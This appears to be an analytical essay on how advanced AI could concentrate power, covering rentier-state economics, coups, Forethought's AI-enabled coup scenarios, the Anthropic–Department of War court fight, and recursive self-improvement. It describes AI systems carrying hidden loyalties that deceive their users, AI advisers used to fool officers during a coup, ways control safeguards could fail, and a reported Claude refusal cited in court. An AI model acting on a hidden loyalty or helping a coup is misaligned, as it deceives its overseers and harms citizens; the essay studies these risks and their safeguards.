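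Suppose a ruler can spend 50 on a public good that is worth 1 to each backer, or share the 50 among the backers. With ten backers, sharing gives each 5, so the ruler shares. With a thousand, sharing gives each only 0.05, so the ruler provides the public good. With 50 backers, the two options are worth the same to each.

Suppose the public good also makes citizens more productive, which raises tax revenue by 60. The ruler can provide it and share out the extra revenue.

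| Number of backers | Each gets, if the ruler shares the 50 | Each gets from the public good alone | Each gets from the public good plus a share of the extra revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.06 |

Even a ruler with ten backers now provides the public good, out of self-interest alone. With ten backers, any extra revenue above 40 is enough, even if it doesn't cover the cost.

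If AI systems did nearly all the work, the government might collect more money than ever, but making citizens healthier or better educated would no longer increase revenue. Without that extra 60, a ruler with fewer than 50 backers would go back to sharing out the money among them, but a leader who needs a thousand backers would still provide the public good. So losing their economic value would hurt citizens most where rulers already depend on very few people. In a democracy, citizens would be in serious danger only if the leader could also manage with far fewer backers.

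Leaders have reason to want to depend on fewer backers. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report that democratic leaders keep their jobs only about half as long, on average, as autocrats. Leaders usually can't shrink their coalition because backers don't know who would be removed next, so most of them oppose a purge. Saddam Hussein avoided this opposition by acting without warning. In July 1979, days after becoming president of Iraq, he called the leading figures of the government together, announced that he had discovered a plot, and read out the names of 68 alleged conspirators one by one. Armed guards removed them, and the regime later executed 22. Those who remained cheered once they realised they were safe.

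Bueno de Mesquita and Smith write the leader's budget as

R + N·t·f(g) ≥ p·g + W·z

The left side is the government's income. R is money that doesn't depend on citizens' work, such as oil revenue or foreign aid, and the rest is tax. Each of the N taxpayers produces f(g) when the government provides g units of public goods, and pays tax on it at rate t. The right side is the government's spending. Each unit of public goods costs p, and each of the W backers receives a private reward of z.

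Some public goods, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, also help people organise against the government. A leader who fears a revolt can either satisfy people by providing more of these goods or make revolt harder by providing fewer. In the model, leaders with small coalitions and plenty of income that doesn't depend on citizens tend to provide fewer. That income increases the danger of revolt, because ordinary people see little of it now and would gain a lot from it under a democracy.

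### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states and companies invest in ordinary people because the investment brings in taxes or profits, and because people can threaten the powerful through votes or revolt. An AI that could do everyone's job would remove the first reason. Governments would live on taxes from AI companies, and spending on schools, roads and welfare would no longer bring any return. Drago and Laine compare such governments to rentier states, which get most of their income from sources other than their citizens' work. Oil provides around 30% of Norway's government revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

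Drago and Laine expect the effects of AI to be worse than those of oil. Oil runs out, so the rulers of oil states have some reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving. Oil states also still need people to drill, guard and administer. In reply to the objection that parents will always want human teachers, they say the demand may well exist but nobody in power would have a reason to fund the schools.

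They also say that if government budgets start to look more like those of oil states, the curse is taking hold. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of average government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. This warning sign is ambiguous, because a democracy that taxed AI companies heavily to pay for a generous basic income would show the same change. Rising revenue from AI companies alongside falling spending on ordinary people would be a clearer sign. Government budgets are still worth watching early, since a state can come to depend on one industry well before the rest of the economy does. By 1900, nitrate and iodine made up 14% of Chile's economy but half of its government's revenue.

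Others reach a similar conclusion from the history of government. States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all have been dictatorships. Democracy has been common for only about two hundred years. Its rise roughly coincided with the Industrial Revolution, which may have made elites less afraid of democracy. Voters can't divide up a factory as easily as an estate, factory owners can move their money elsewhere, and owners benefit when the state educates their workers. City crowds and workers who could halt production also made it harder to refuse people the vote. Automation might undo several of these changes. A large class of people living on state payments might demand far more redistribution, and elites would gain nothing from educating them.

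Two hundred years is too short a period to prove much either way. European witch-hunting spread and died out within about two centuries, while Christianity and Islam have been spreading for well over a thousand years. It is also uncertain how much industrialisation contributed to democracy.

### What oil has done to democracy

If a government's income from AI is like income from oil, studies of oil states should show what to expect. Comparisons between countries seem to support Drago and Laine. Across 113 states between 1971 and 1997, exporting oil was strongly associated with authoritarian rule. The association also held outside the Middle East and for exports of other minerals, but not for exports of other commodities. Governments with mineral wealth may use low taxes and favours to keep people quiet, or spend the money on security forces. Growth based on oil may also bring fewer of the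 social changes that tend to produce democracy.

But comparing countries can mislead, because oil states may have differed from other states before they had oil. The Gulf monarchies, for example, had autocratic rulers before anyone drilled there. In *A Reappraisal of the Resource Curse*, Haber and Menaldo (2008) compiled much longer historical records to test whether individual countries became less democratic as they came to depend on oil or minerals. They found no such link, nor any link between this dependence and less complete transitions to democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent also used data over time and found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on democracy scores or on ratings of civil liberties and political rights.

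Oil might still matter in some countries even if the average across all countries shows no effect. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this with data on up to 134 countries between 1962 and 1999. They looked at countries where protests, riots, strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions had become more common, and at what had changed five years later. Where leaders depended on very few people, extra oil income or foreign aid worth 10% of the economy lowered an index of civil liberties, access to radio and similar goods by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Where leaders depended on many people, it made no significant difference.

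The effects on political institutions were small. An increase in oil exports equal to 10% of the economy shrank the coalition by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also call their measure of revolutionary threat primitive.

Drago and Laine cite Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which earned similar amounts per person from natural resources and each had one autocrat in power from the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog attribute generosity like Oman's to the threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would protect people from an autocrat with advanced AI, who could detect plots early, put down uprisings with drones, and withdraw the benefits once the danger had passed. In Acemoglu and Robinson's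 model, temporary payments are also unreliable because rulers can stop them once the threat of revolt passes.

Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption and a capable civil service before it found oil. Its government now shares the benefits of that oil through a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not. The decline in most countries conflicts with Haber and Menaldo's overall results, but both studies suggest that established democracies can handle oil wealth.

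It's less clear that they could handle AI, because oil raises only R in the budget equation above. Citizens can still work and pay tax, so even a greedy ruler with oil gains something by educating them. AI that replaced workers would raise R and also remove most of that gain, since f(g) would barely rise with g. No country has experienced this, so studies of oil can neither confirm nor rule out the intelligence curse.

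### Could voters hold on to their power?

Citizens of democracies could still vote even if nobody needed their work. In the example above, a leader who needs a thousand backers has to serve the public regardless of where the money comes from. Regular elections also remove leaders before they have been in office long. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023), in *Political Life Cycles*, found that leaders provide fewer public goods and freedoms the longer they hold power, though the size of their coalition matters more. So the main danger to democracies is that an elected leader might find a way to stop depending on voters. How easily a leader could do that depends largely on soldiers, judges and officials.

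Democracies, especially rich ones, have rarely collapsed. *Why Democracies Survive*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes Fascist Italy and Nazi Germany as terrible exceptions, since countless politicians have wanted to imitate Mussolini and Hitler and few have come close. Whether this record is reassuring depends on why rich democracies survive. AI could make them safer if they survive because people who live comfortably have a lot to lose from political chaos, but much more fragile if they survive because their economies need millions of educated people who are hard to coerce. Every rich democracy so far has had both advantages, so we can't tell from their survival which one mattered.

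Voters could also write payments into law, or even into a constitution, while they still have influence. This would make promises more reliable, because a legal right is harder to withdraw than a favour. But laws work only while courts and officials enforce them, and a payment can lose its importance without anybody repealing it. Suppose a payment starts at 20% of national output and rises only with prices. If the economy grew by 18% a year, as it eventually does in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI simulation, the payment would be worth less than 4% of output after ten years. Recipients would be no poorer, but they would have a much smaller share of the resources that buy political influence. Linking the payment to national output would prevent this.

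Pensioners may be the best evidence that people can keep political power without working. Most of them pay little tax on wages, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, partly because so many of them vote. A state that no longer needed young people's work might treat them the same way.

But workers have their own reasons to support pensions. They expect to grow old, they would otherwise have to look after their parents themselves, and many feel that pensioners have earned the money. The owners of AI companies would have none of these reasons to support people who had never worked. Pensions therefore show that votes can secure a large share of income while elections work, but pensioners have never had to defend elections against people who needed no workers.

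Drago and Laine want to preserve people's economic value by developing AI that helps them do their jobs, and later by giving everyone AI systems that act for them personally. This looks difficult because they also predict that human involvement will eventually slow AI systems down and make the results worse, and that companies that refuse to replace staff will lose to those that do. A government could subsidise human work, but it would have to continue after it no longer needed the workers. Their other proposal, to strengthen democratic institutions before AI replaces workers, fits the evidence from oil better, since Norway already had a strong democracy when it began earning oil money.

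## Could AI let a few people command force without soldiers who can refuse?

An elected leader who tried to stop depending on voters would soon depend on soldiers and police instead. They would have to enforce the new order, or at least stay in their barracks while others did. Research on coups, protest movements and conscription suggests that rulers could seldom count on this cooperation, and that ordinary people sometimes gained from rulers needing it. The robot soldiers that Arendt imagined could free rulers from that need.

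### Why plotters have to convince other officers

The stronger side doesn't always win a coup. For *Seizing power*, the political scientist Singh studied 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and conducted 300 hours of interviews with participants. As the historian Orbach (2017) explains in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Singh rejects the idea that a coup is a battle or a kind of election in which officers back the side they agree with. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed joined whichever side seemed likelier to win, out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers, and said their political beliefs had little to do with the choice.

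Game theorists call this a coordination game, because each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to choose. Suppose an officer prefers the current government. Backing the government is worth 10 to him if it wins, backing the plotters is worth 4 if they win, and being on the losing side is worth −20. If he thinks the coup has a 30% chance of succeeding, backing the government is worth 1 on average and backing the coup −12.8. If he thinks it has a 70% chance, the figures are −11 and −3.2, so he joins a coup he dislikes. He switches sides when he thinks the coup's chance of success is above about 56%.

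Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won. Australian Outlook's review of the book describes how they bluff senior officers into thinking that most of the army has joined them, which Singh calls "making a fact". This is why they rush to seize radio and television stations. It also helps explain why generals, who have the connections to control what other officers hear, succeed more often than captains. Coups are rarely bloody, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, because officers don't want to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause.

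The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 shows how much soldiers' ability to refuse matters. The plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. Yeltsin's side spread the message that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters became so unsure of their soldiers that they called off the attack on parliament, and the coup soon collapsed. They would have had much less reason to hesitate if their tanks had needed no crews.

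Singh probably underrates the importance of beliefs and civilians in coups. Orbach points out that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana and that his data begin only in 1950. In the German plot of July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not turn against Hitler while he was alive, so the plot fell apart once people knew he had survived. In Tokyo in 1936, some undecided officers seemed ready to join a revolt until the emperor ordered the army to crush it. In Turkey in 2016, plotters captured a major television station, but President Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Officers try to join the winning side, but their guess about who will win depends partly on whom soldiers and citizens are willing to obey.

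### When soldiers won't shoot

Governments that face mass protest also need obedience from people much further down the ranks. Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) compared major resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%.

They attribute part of this gap to defection by soldiers, police and officials. Security forces are more likely to worry about the political and personal consequences of attacking unarmed demonstrators than of fighting armed rebels. They can also change sides more safely, because a peaceful movement is unlikely to kill them. According to E-International Relations' review of Chenoweth and Stephan's later book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, the two found that defections by security forces raise a campaign's chance of success by 60%.

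That figure may overstate how much defection causes success. If soldiers behave like Singh's officers, many will defect because the government already looks doomed. Organisers may also choose peaceful methods more often where they expect soldiers to hold back. Even so, governments have sometimes fallen because their own forces stopped obeying, and this would not happen with an automated police force that kept following orders. Attacks on peaceful crowds could still bring more people onto the streets and lead other countries to impose sanctions.

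Soldiers have also won political rights in exchange for their service. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested this with data going back to 1817. They considered two reasons rulers might extend the vote: citizens might otherwise refuse compulsory service, or rulers might fear a revolt by the masses they have armed. In 47 of the 1,371 country-years in which some men still lacked the vote, a government extended it to men of more social classes. Conscription made this more likely, but only during wars, and it had no link to other democratic reforms.

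This pattern fits a bargain better than a threat of revolt. Fear of revolt should peak after a war, when armed men come home, and should produce other reforms as well as wider voting rights. Some economists also argue that conscripts fight well only if they expect to benefit, so an oligarchy that needs a mass army has a reason to promise them a share of the country's wealth.

Voting rights granted in wartime can outlast the military need that led to them. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from anyone as a result. Ingesson and colleagues found no evidence that conscript armies protect democracies from coups, although the American general George Marshall and many others believed they do. A possible reason, suggested by Singh's work, is that officers' decisions matter more in a coup than those of ordinary soldiers. Replacing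 infantry with robots would therefore remove a check on repression, but a check on coups would remain as long as many separate officers commanded the robots.

### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose a president orders the army to close parliament and needs all 50 of its commanders to comply. If each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all 50 comply is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%. If automation allows five commanders, each just as likely to refuse, to control the same force, the chance that all of them comply rises to 0.95 to the power of 5, or about 77%.

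Real refusals aren't independent, because commanders hear the same news, went to the same academies and watch one another for signs of what they will do. Suppose that in nine cases out of ten the order looks lawful and likely to succeed, and each commander has a 1% chance of refusing. In the tenth case the president looks weak, and each has a 41% chance of refusing. The average is still 5%, but the results change a great deal.

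| How commanders decide | Chance that all 50 comply | Chance that all 5 comply |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 8% | 77% |
| Influenced by how strong the president looks | 54% | 86% |
| All in exactly the same way | 95% | 95% |

These probabilities are only illustrations, but they show that having many commanders protects a country less when they think alike. The president also has more to gain from appearing strong, because appearances then affect all the commanders at once.

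Identical copies of one AI system would be close to the bottom row. Given the same order and information, they would probably all comply or all refuse. A thousand robots running the same software would therefore offer little more protection than one, and whether they refused would depend almost entirely on how their designers had built the software.

### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

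The fullest account of this danger is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and they stress that this is far beyond what AI could do when they wrote. They describe three ways such AI could make coups easier.

Leaders could openly replace people with AI systems that put the leaders' orders first. A president is often the formal head of the armed forces, so asking for robots that obey the president would sound normal. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. Their designers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which takes priority when they conflict. The robots follow some illegal orders, although nobody was planning a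 coup when the government bought them.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. Such a system would appear to serve the army or ministry that used it while working for someone else, most likely a senior figure at the company that developed it. Forethought judged in 2025 that AI could already deceive its users, but only in basic ways that were easy to discover, and that giving a prominent system a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing would have been very hard at the time. Forethought expects this to get easier if AI systems take over most of the work of building AI, because fewer people would see what was happening. Detection tools will improve too, and nobody knows whether concealment or detection will improve faster.

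Finally, a few people could have capabilities that nobody else has. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers, and those developers to keep their most dangerous systems from the public for safety reasons. Senior executives or officials might still insist on unrestricted access. Restricting access can therefore protect the public from criminals and terrorists while making a coup easier.

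These dangers reinforce one another. For example, a president with much better AI advisers than anybody else could ask them which military systems would obey an unlawful order. But the argument assumes that AI becomes much more capable, institutions adopt it widely, and safeguards fail or never exist. Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high" but doesn't put a probability on it.

### Three kinds of seizure

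Officers, presidents and company executives would start from very different positions.

| | Military coup | Self-coup | Privately built force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who seizes power | Senior officers | A leader already in office | The head of an AI company |
| Starting advantage | Direct command of some units | Legal authority over the armed forces and the budget | Ownership of AI systems, robots and factories |
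| What AI could add | Units that need no persuading, or control of other units' systems | Forces and officials that put the leader's orders above the law | Weapons made quickly, without workers who could warn anyone |
| Who could still stop it | Other services and loyal officers | Courts, legislators and commanders who refuse | The state's armed forces, if they notice in time |

AI could help with a military coup even if human soldiers still did all the fighting. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters gain control of it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has already succeeded. Singh calls this tactic "making a fact". Using an AI adviser could work better than a television broadcast because each officer would hear the claim from a source he trusted. Officers who used several independent advisers, or phoned one another, would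 be harder to fool.

A self-coup probably needs the least new technology, because the leader already gives lawful orders and can present each step as a lawful order. Forethought also describes a version without automated weapons, in which a president uses AI to watch opponents, prosecute them selectively and replace reluctant officials.

A private force would be the hardest to build. Today, raising an army takes many people and a lot of time, so a government would notice a private one and shut it down. Forethought imagines a company that has replaced all its staff with AI, owns a huge number of factories and robots, and switches them to making weapons when the government tries to break it up. The company would have to outgrow the state's ability to supervise it long before that point. A president could also use such factories to build a personal guard by abusing military contracts, which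 seems easier, since the state would provide the money and authority.

### How far armies had automated by late 2026

Some weapons have long been able to choose their targets in narrow situations. The Phalanx gun on American warships can detect and shoot down incoming missiles without a person approving each shot, and Israel's Harpy drone searches for radar signals and dives into their source. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, some drones can follow a target at the end of their flight after jamming has cut off the pilot. The US Defense Department's policy, revised in 2023, does not ban autonomous weapons but requires that people can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force.

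None of these weapons can do what a coup requires. Plotters need to guard ministries, arrest politicians, control crowds and respond to the unexpected. No army has publicly fielded robots that could replace soldiers in all these tasks. Forethought wrote in 2025 that military AI systems were built to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for keeping within the law, and were not autonomous or widespread enough for hackers to stage a coup with them.

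Partial autonomy matters too, because each step that lets fewer people operate more weapons moves an army from the 50 commanders in the example towards the five. Armed forces also increasingly use general AI models for intelligence and planning, and in 2026 the United States government and one of its suppliers went to court over how far those uses could go.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

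Anthropic supplied its AI model Claude to the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. According to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a court opinion, the company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

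In January 2026, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told the Department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth then publicly declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Department bar a company's products from its systems and from contractors' work for the Department. He made the formal determination four days later, on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 6 March the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

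The Department had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose actions can create a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Department, by two votes to one |
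| On free speech | The Department unlawfully punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy | The Department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements |
| Result | Permanent injunction against this designation | The exclusion stands |

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the Washington judges distinguished the California ruling instead of rejecting it, because the 2018 law is worded to cover a wider range of people. The majority held that a supplier could be a risk without meaning any harm. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent.

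The majority's evidence included that Claude had once refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had claimed a possible military operation would break its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court found it reasonable for the Department to fear loss of life if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It adds that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals.

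On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the legally required notice and chance to reply. The panel had treated the procedural failure as harmless. A week later, 17 former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations filed a brief supporting a rehearing. They called the process a sham in which the decision came first and the reasons afterwards. They also said that developers would stop setting safeguards if the Department could exclude them over any safeguard it disliked.

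A think tank aligned with Trump backed the Department on 10 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*. On 18 November the government asked the court to deny a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. At that point, both the exclusion and the California injunction against the other designation remained in force.

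The Department had a serious argument. Voters elect the president, who appoints the secretary of war, but they don't elect Anthropic. A company that could stop a lawful operation through its contract or its software would hold some power over the armed forces, and Forethought's concern about hidden loyalties is also about the power of AI developers over armies. But a promise to use AI only lawfully leaves the Department to decide, at least at first, what the law allows. Such a promise offers little protection against a self-coup, in which the leader's lawyers would declare each order legal.

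A single company's refusal also has limited effect, because a government looking for AI needs only one supplier to agree, whereas a president who needs all 50 commanders fails if one refuses. If five suppliers each had a 90% chance of refusing a contract term, independently of one another, there would still be a 41% chance that at least one accepted. Limits that apply to every supplier, such as those written into law, would not have this weakness.

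### Who would still be needed?

Automated forces would still need people for a long time to repair drones, deliver ammunition, run the power supply and keep communications working, and all of these people could refuse. In March 1920, for example, rebel troops took Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor, but a general strike and uncooperative civil servants ended his government within days. Orbach lists this coup among the cases missing from Singh's data, and it counts against Singh's view that mass civil action is unlikely to stop a successful coup.

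But mechanics and electricians can't stop a coup in its first hours by refusing to work if the drones already have charged batteries and full magazines. Their refusal would matter in the following weeks, and by then many of them might believe that the new ruler would stay in power. Forethought imagines AI that can also do physical work, and then even this later resistance would fail. Until robots can maintain and supply other robots, automation may make it much easier to seize power than to keep it.

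Rival armed services are another obstacle. Many countries have separate armies, navies, police forces and intelligence agencies, and a plotter who controls one still has to deal with the others. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for a coup, but only when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Automation could weaken this check. If all the services bought systems built with the same AI, one hidden loyalty or security flaw might affect them all. Singh also found that officers are reluctant to sacrifice their soldiers, so a plotter whose machines would certainly fire might only need to threaten force. But officers might fight back more readily against machines than against fellow soldiers.

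Armies also buy equipment slowly, since warships and aircraft stay in service for decades and military testing takes years. This gives governments time to set rules, but perhaps not much, because software changes far faster. The Department of War ordered the removal of a supplier's products about two months after demanding new contract terms, though it allowed up to six more months to remove them. Forethought also expects competition between states to push armies to adopt new weapons quickly, especially in wartime. And since a few battalions can be enough to seize power, a country could become vulnerable long before it had automated most of its forces. A single automated unit near the capital might be more dangerous than a large robot army on a distant border.

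### Possible brakes

The most direct way to preserve the protection provided by soldiers who can refuse orders is to require several people to control large automated forces. Forethought suggests that junior officers could each command a small group of weapons, so a general could use them all only through human subordinates. Alternatively, using a large group of weapons could require approval from several people, with more approvals for bigger decisions and perhaps a court that could veto unlawful orders. If five people had to approve an unlawful order and each independently had a 50% chance of doing so, it would pass only about 3% of the time. If the president had chosen all five for loyalty and each had a 95% chance of approving, it would pass about 77% of the time. So the rules for appointing and dismissing the approvers matter at least as much as their number.

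Waiting for approval could be disastrous when missiles are on their way, so such a rule would need exceptions for defence. A plotter could try to exploit them by presenting a coup as a response to an attack. Forethought also suggests a remote off-switch under human control that doesn't rely on the AI's own judgment. The people holding the switch would have considerable power, so several people would have to share control of it too.

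Designers could also build military AI to obey the law and refuse illegal orders. This would work well for clear cases, such as an order to shoot peaceful legislators, but less well in a constitutional crisis, when a president, a court and a parliament disagree about what the law is. The AI might also lack the information to judge, and some steps towards a coup may be legal. Forethought considers letting AI defer to a committee on unclear questions, but warns that the committee could then stage a coup itself.

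Commanders may resist such a safeguard because it only works if the AI sometimes refuses an order that a commander insists is legal. In the Washington ruling, the judges accepted the possibility that Claude would refuse to cooperate as a reasonable ground for excluding it. A robot that would refuse to take part in a coup might also refuse orders in battle. Legislators could resolve part of this conflict by specifying in advance which orders they want AI to refuse.

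Forethought suggests, more speculatively, that a country could avoid much of the problem by never using fully autonomous weapons against its own citizens. Only human soldiers would be allowed to put down a domestic revolt, so a ruler would still have to persuade them. The rule is fairly easy to state and check because it depends on where the weapons are fired and at whom. It would help less if the ruler could automate the police or use the weapons to keep human units in their barracks.

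Buying from several suppliers would limit the damage from any one hidden loyalty. The suppliers would have to use AI from different developers, since three robot makers relying on one developer's AI could all have the same flaw. But if a country split its automated forces equally between three independent suppliers, a hidden loyalty in one supplier's systems would still put a third of those forces at risk, which is much more than a few battalions. The other two thirds would have to be able to act against that third quickly, and someone would have to order them to do so.

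A ruler who already commanded loyal automated forces could ignore any of these rules, so governments would need to adopt them before adopting the weapons. Forethought responds that many people would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, and that some safeguards are hard for one side to remove. It gives the example of the terms of service in contracts between governments and AI companies, which a government can't change on its own. Less than a year after Forethought's report came out, the Department of War excluded a supplier that had refused to change its terms.

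## Could the leader in AI research pull away from every rival?

A government can replace one AI supplier with another only while several companies offer systems of similar quality. One company might pull ahead if AI systems took over AI research, because the company with the best system would then also have the best researchers. Some people expect a lead of a few months to grow into a large gap in capability, and eventually into an economic or military lead over other countries. Others think that slow experiments, scarce hardware and imitation will keep the leaders close together.

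### How a lead could feed on itself

Developers make AI more capable by using more compute and by finding methods that use it better. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) rates methods by their algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new method reaches the same capability with half the compute.

Suppose a company finds a method that lets it train a more capable model on the computers it already owns. That model writes code faster and picks better experiments, so the company finds its next improvement sooner and uses it to train an even better model.

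But each improvement may be harder to find than the last. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI so quickly that capability accelerates sharply. Cunningham and colleagues point out that progress could instead slow down, even if AI did all the research, if good ideas got scarce faster than AI researchers got better.

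They express the condition as an elasticity, the percentage by which the pace of discovery rises when efficiency is 1% higher and the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay the same. If the elasticity is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. If it is exactly 1, efficiency keeps growing by the same percentage each year, and if it is below 1, that percentage shrinks. In the simplest case, AI does all the research and doubling efficiency also doubles research effort. The loop then keeps its pace if each doubling of research effort doubles efficiency, and speeds up if it more than doubles efficiency.

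The table shows what this means for a company whose first doubling takes 12 months and for a rival that starts on the same path six months later and learns nothing from the leader.

| | Elasticity 0.8 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months taken by the first four doublings | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| Leader's efficiency after three years (start = 1) | 6.3 | 8 | 68 |
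| Rival's efficiency at the same moment | 4.9 | 5.7 | 14 |
| Leader's advantage | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 4.9 times |

A developer with a six-month lead is ahead by the progress it made in the past six months, so the same lead matters far more when progress is fast.

With an elasticity of 1.5, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about 41 months. That is impossible in practice, so the elasticity would have to fall at some point. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts that run into a limit and stop. A spurt could still matter a great deal for power if the leader used its advantage before the rival caught up.

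### What could slow the loop down

Companies need compute to test research ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute in 2024 to train the models it released, and the rest for experiments. If AI researchers produced ten times as many ideas but the company could test no more than before, most of the ideas would have to wait. Economists have tried to measure how well extra research labour can make up for a shortage of compute, but the results are inconclusive.

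New methods may also need bigger computers to work well. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, estimate that training methods have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If this gap is inherent to AI, better methods would help less and less without more hardware. But the gap could instead exist because researchers knew that computers were about to get bigger and looked for methods that would suit them.

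AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose a company trains a model in two steps that each use 50 units of compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 55. Even if that step needed no compute at all, the total would still be 50, so efficiency could at most double until AI improved the other step too.

AI probably improves fastest at tasks where a computer can easily check the result, such as making code run faster. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to such tasks is more likely in the near term than one that makes AI better at everything. A limited acceleration might barely change economic growth. But it is also easy to check whether someone has broken into a computer system, so the owner of such an AI might gain an advantage in cyberattacks long before it produced better medicines or factories.

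### What AI companies report about their own research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer now adds eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because line counts don't measure quality.

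Anthropic also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, using about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' solution did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

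In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude does none of the work fully autonomously. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, according to its post about the index.

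OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human work. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI warns that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as these figures.

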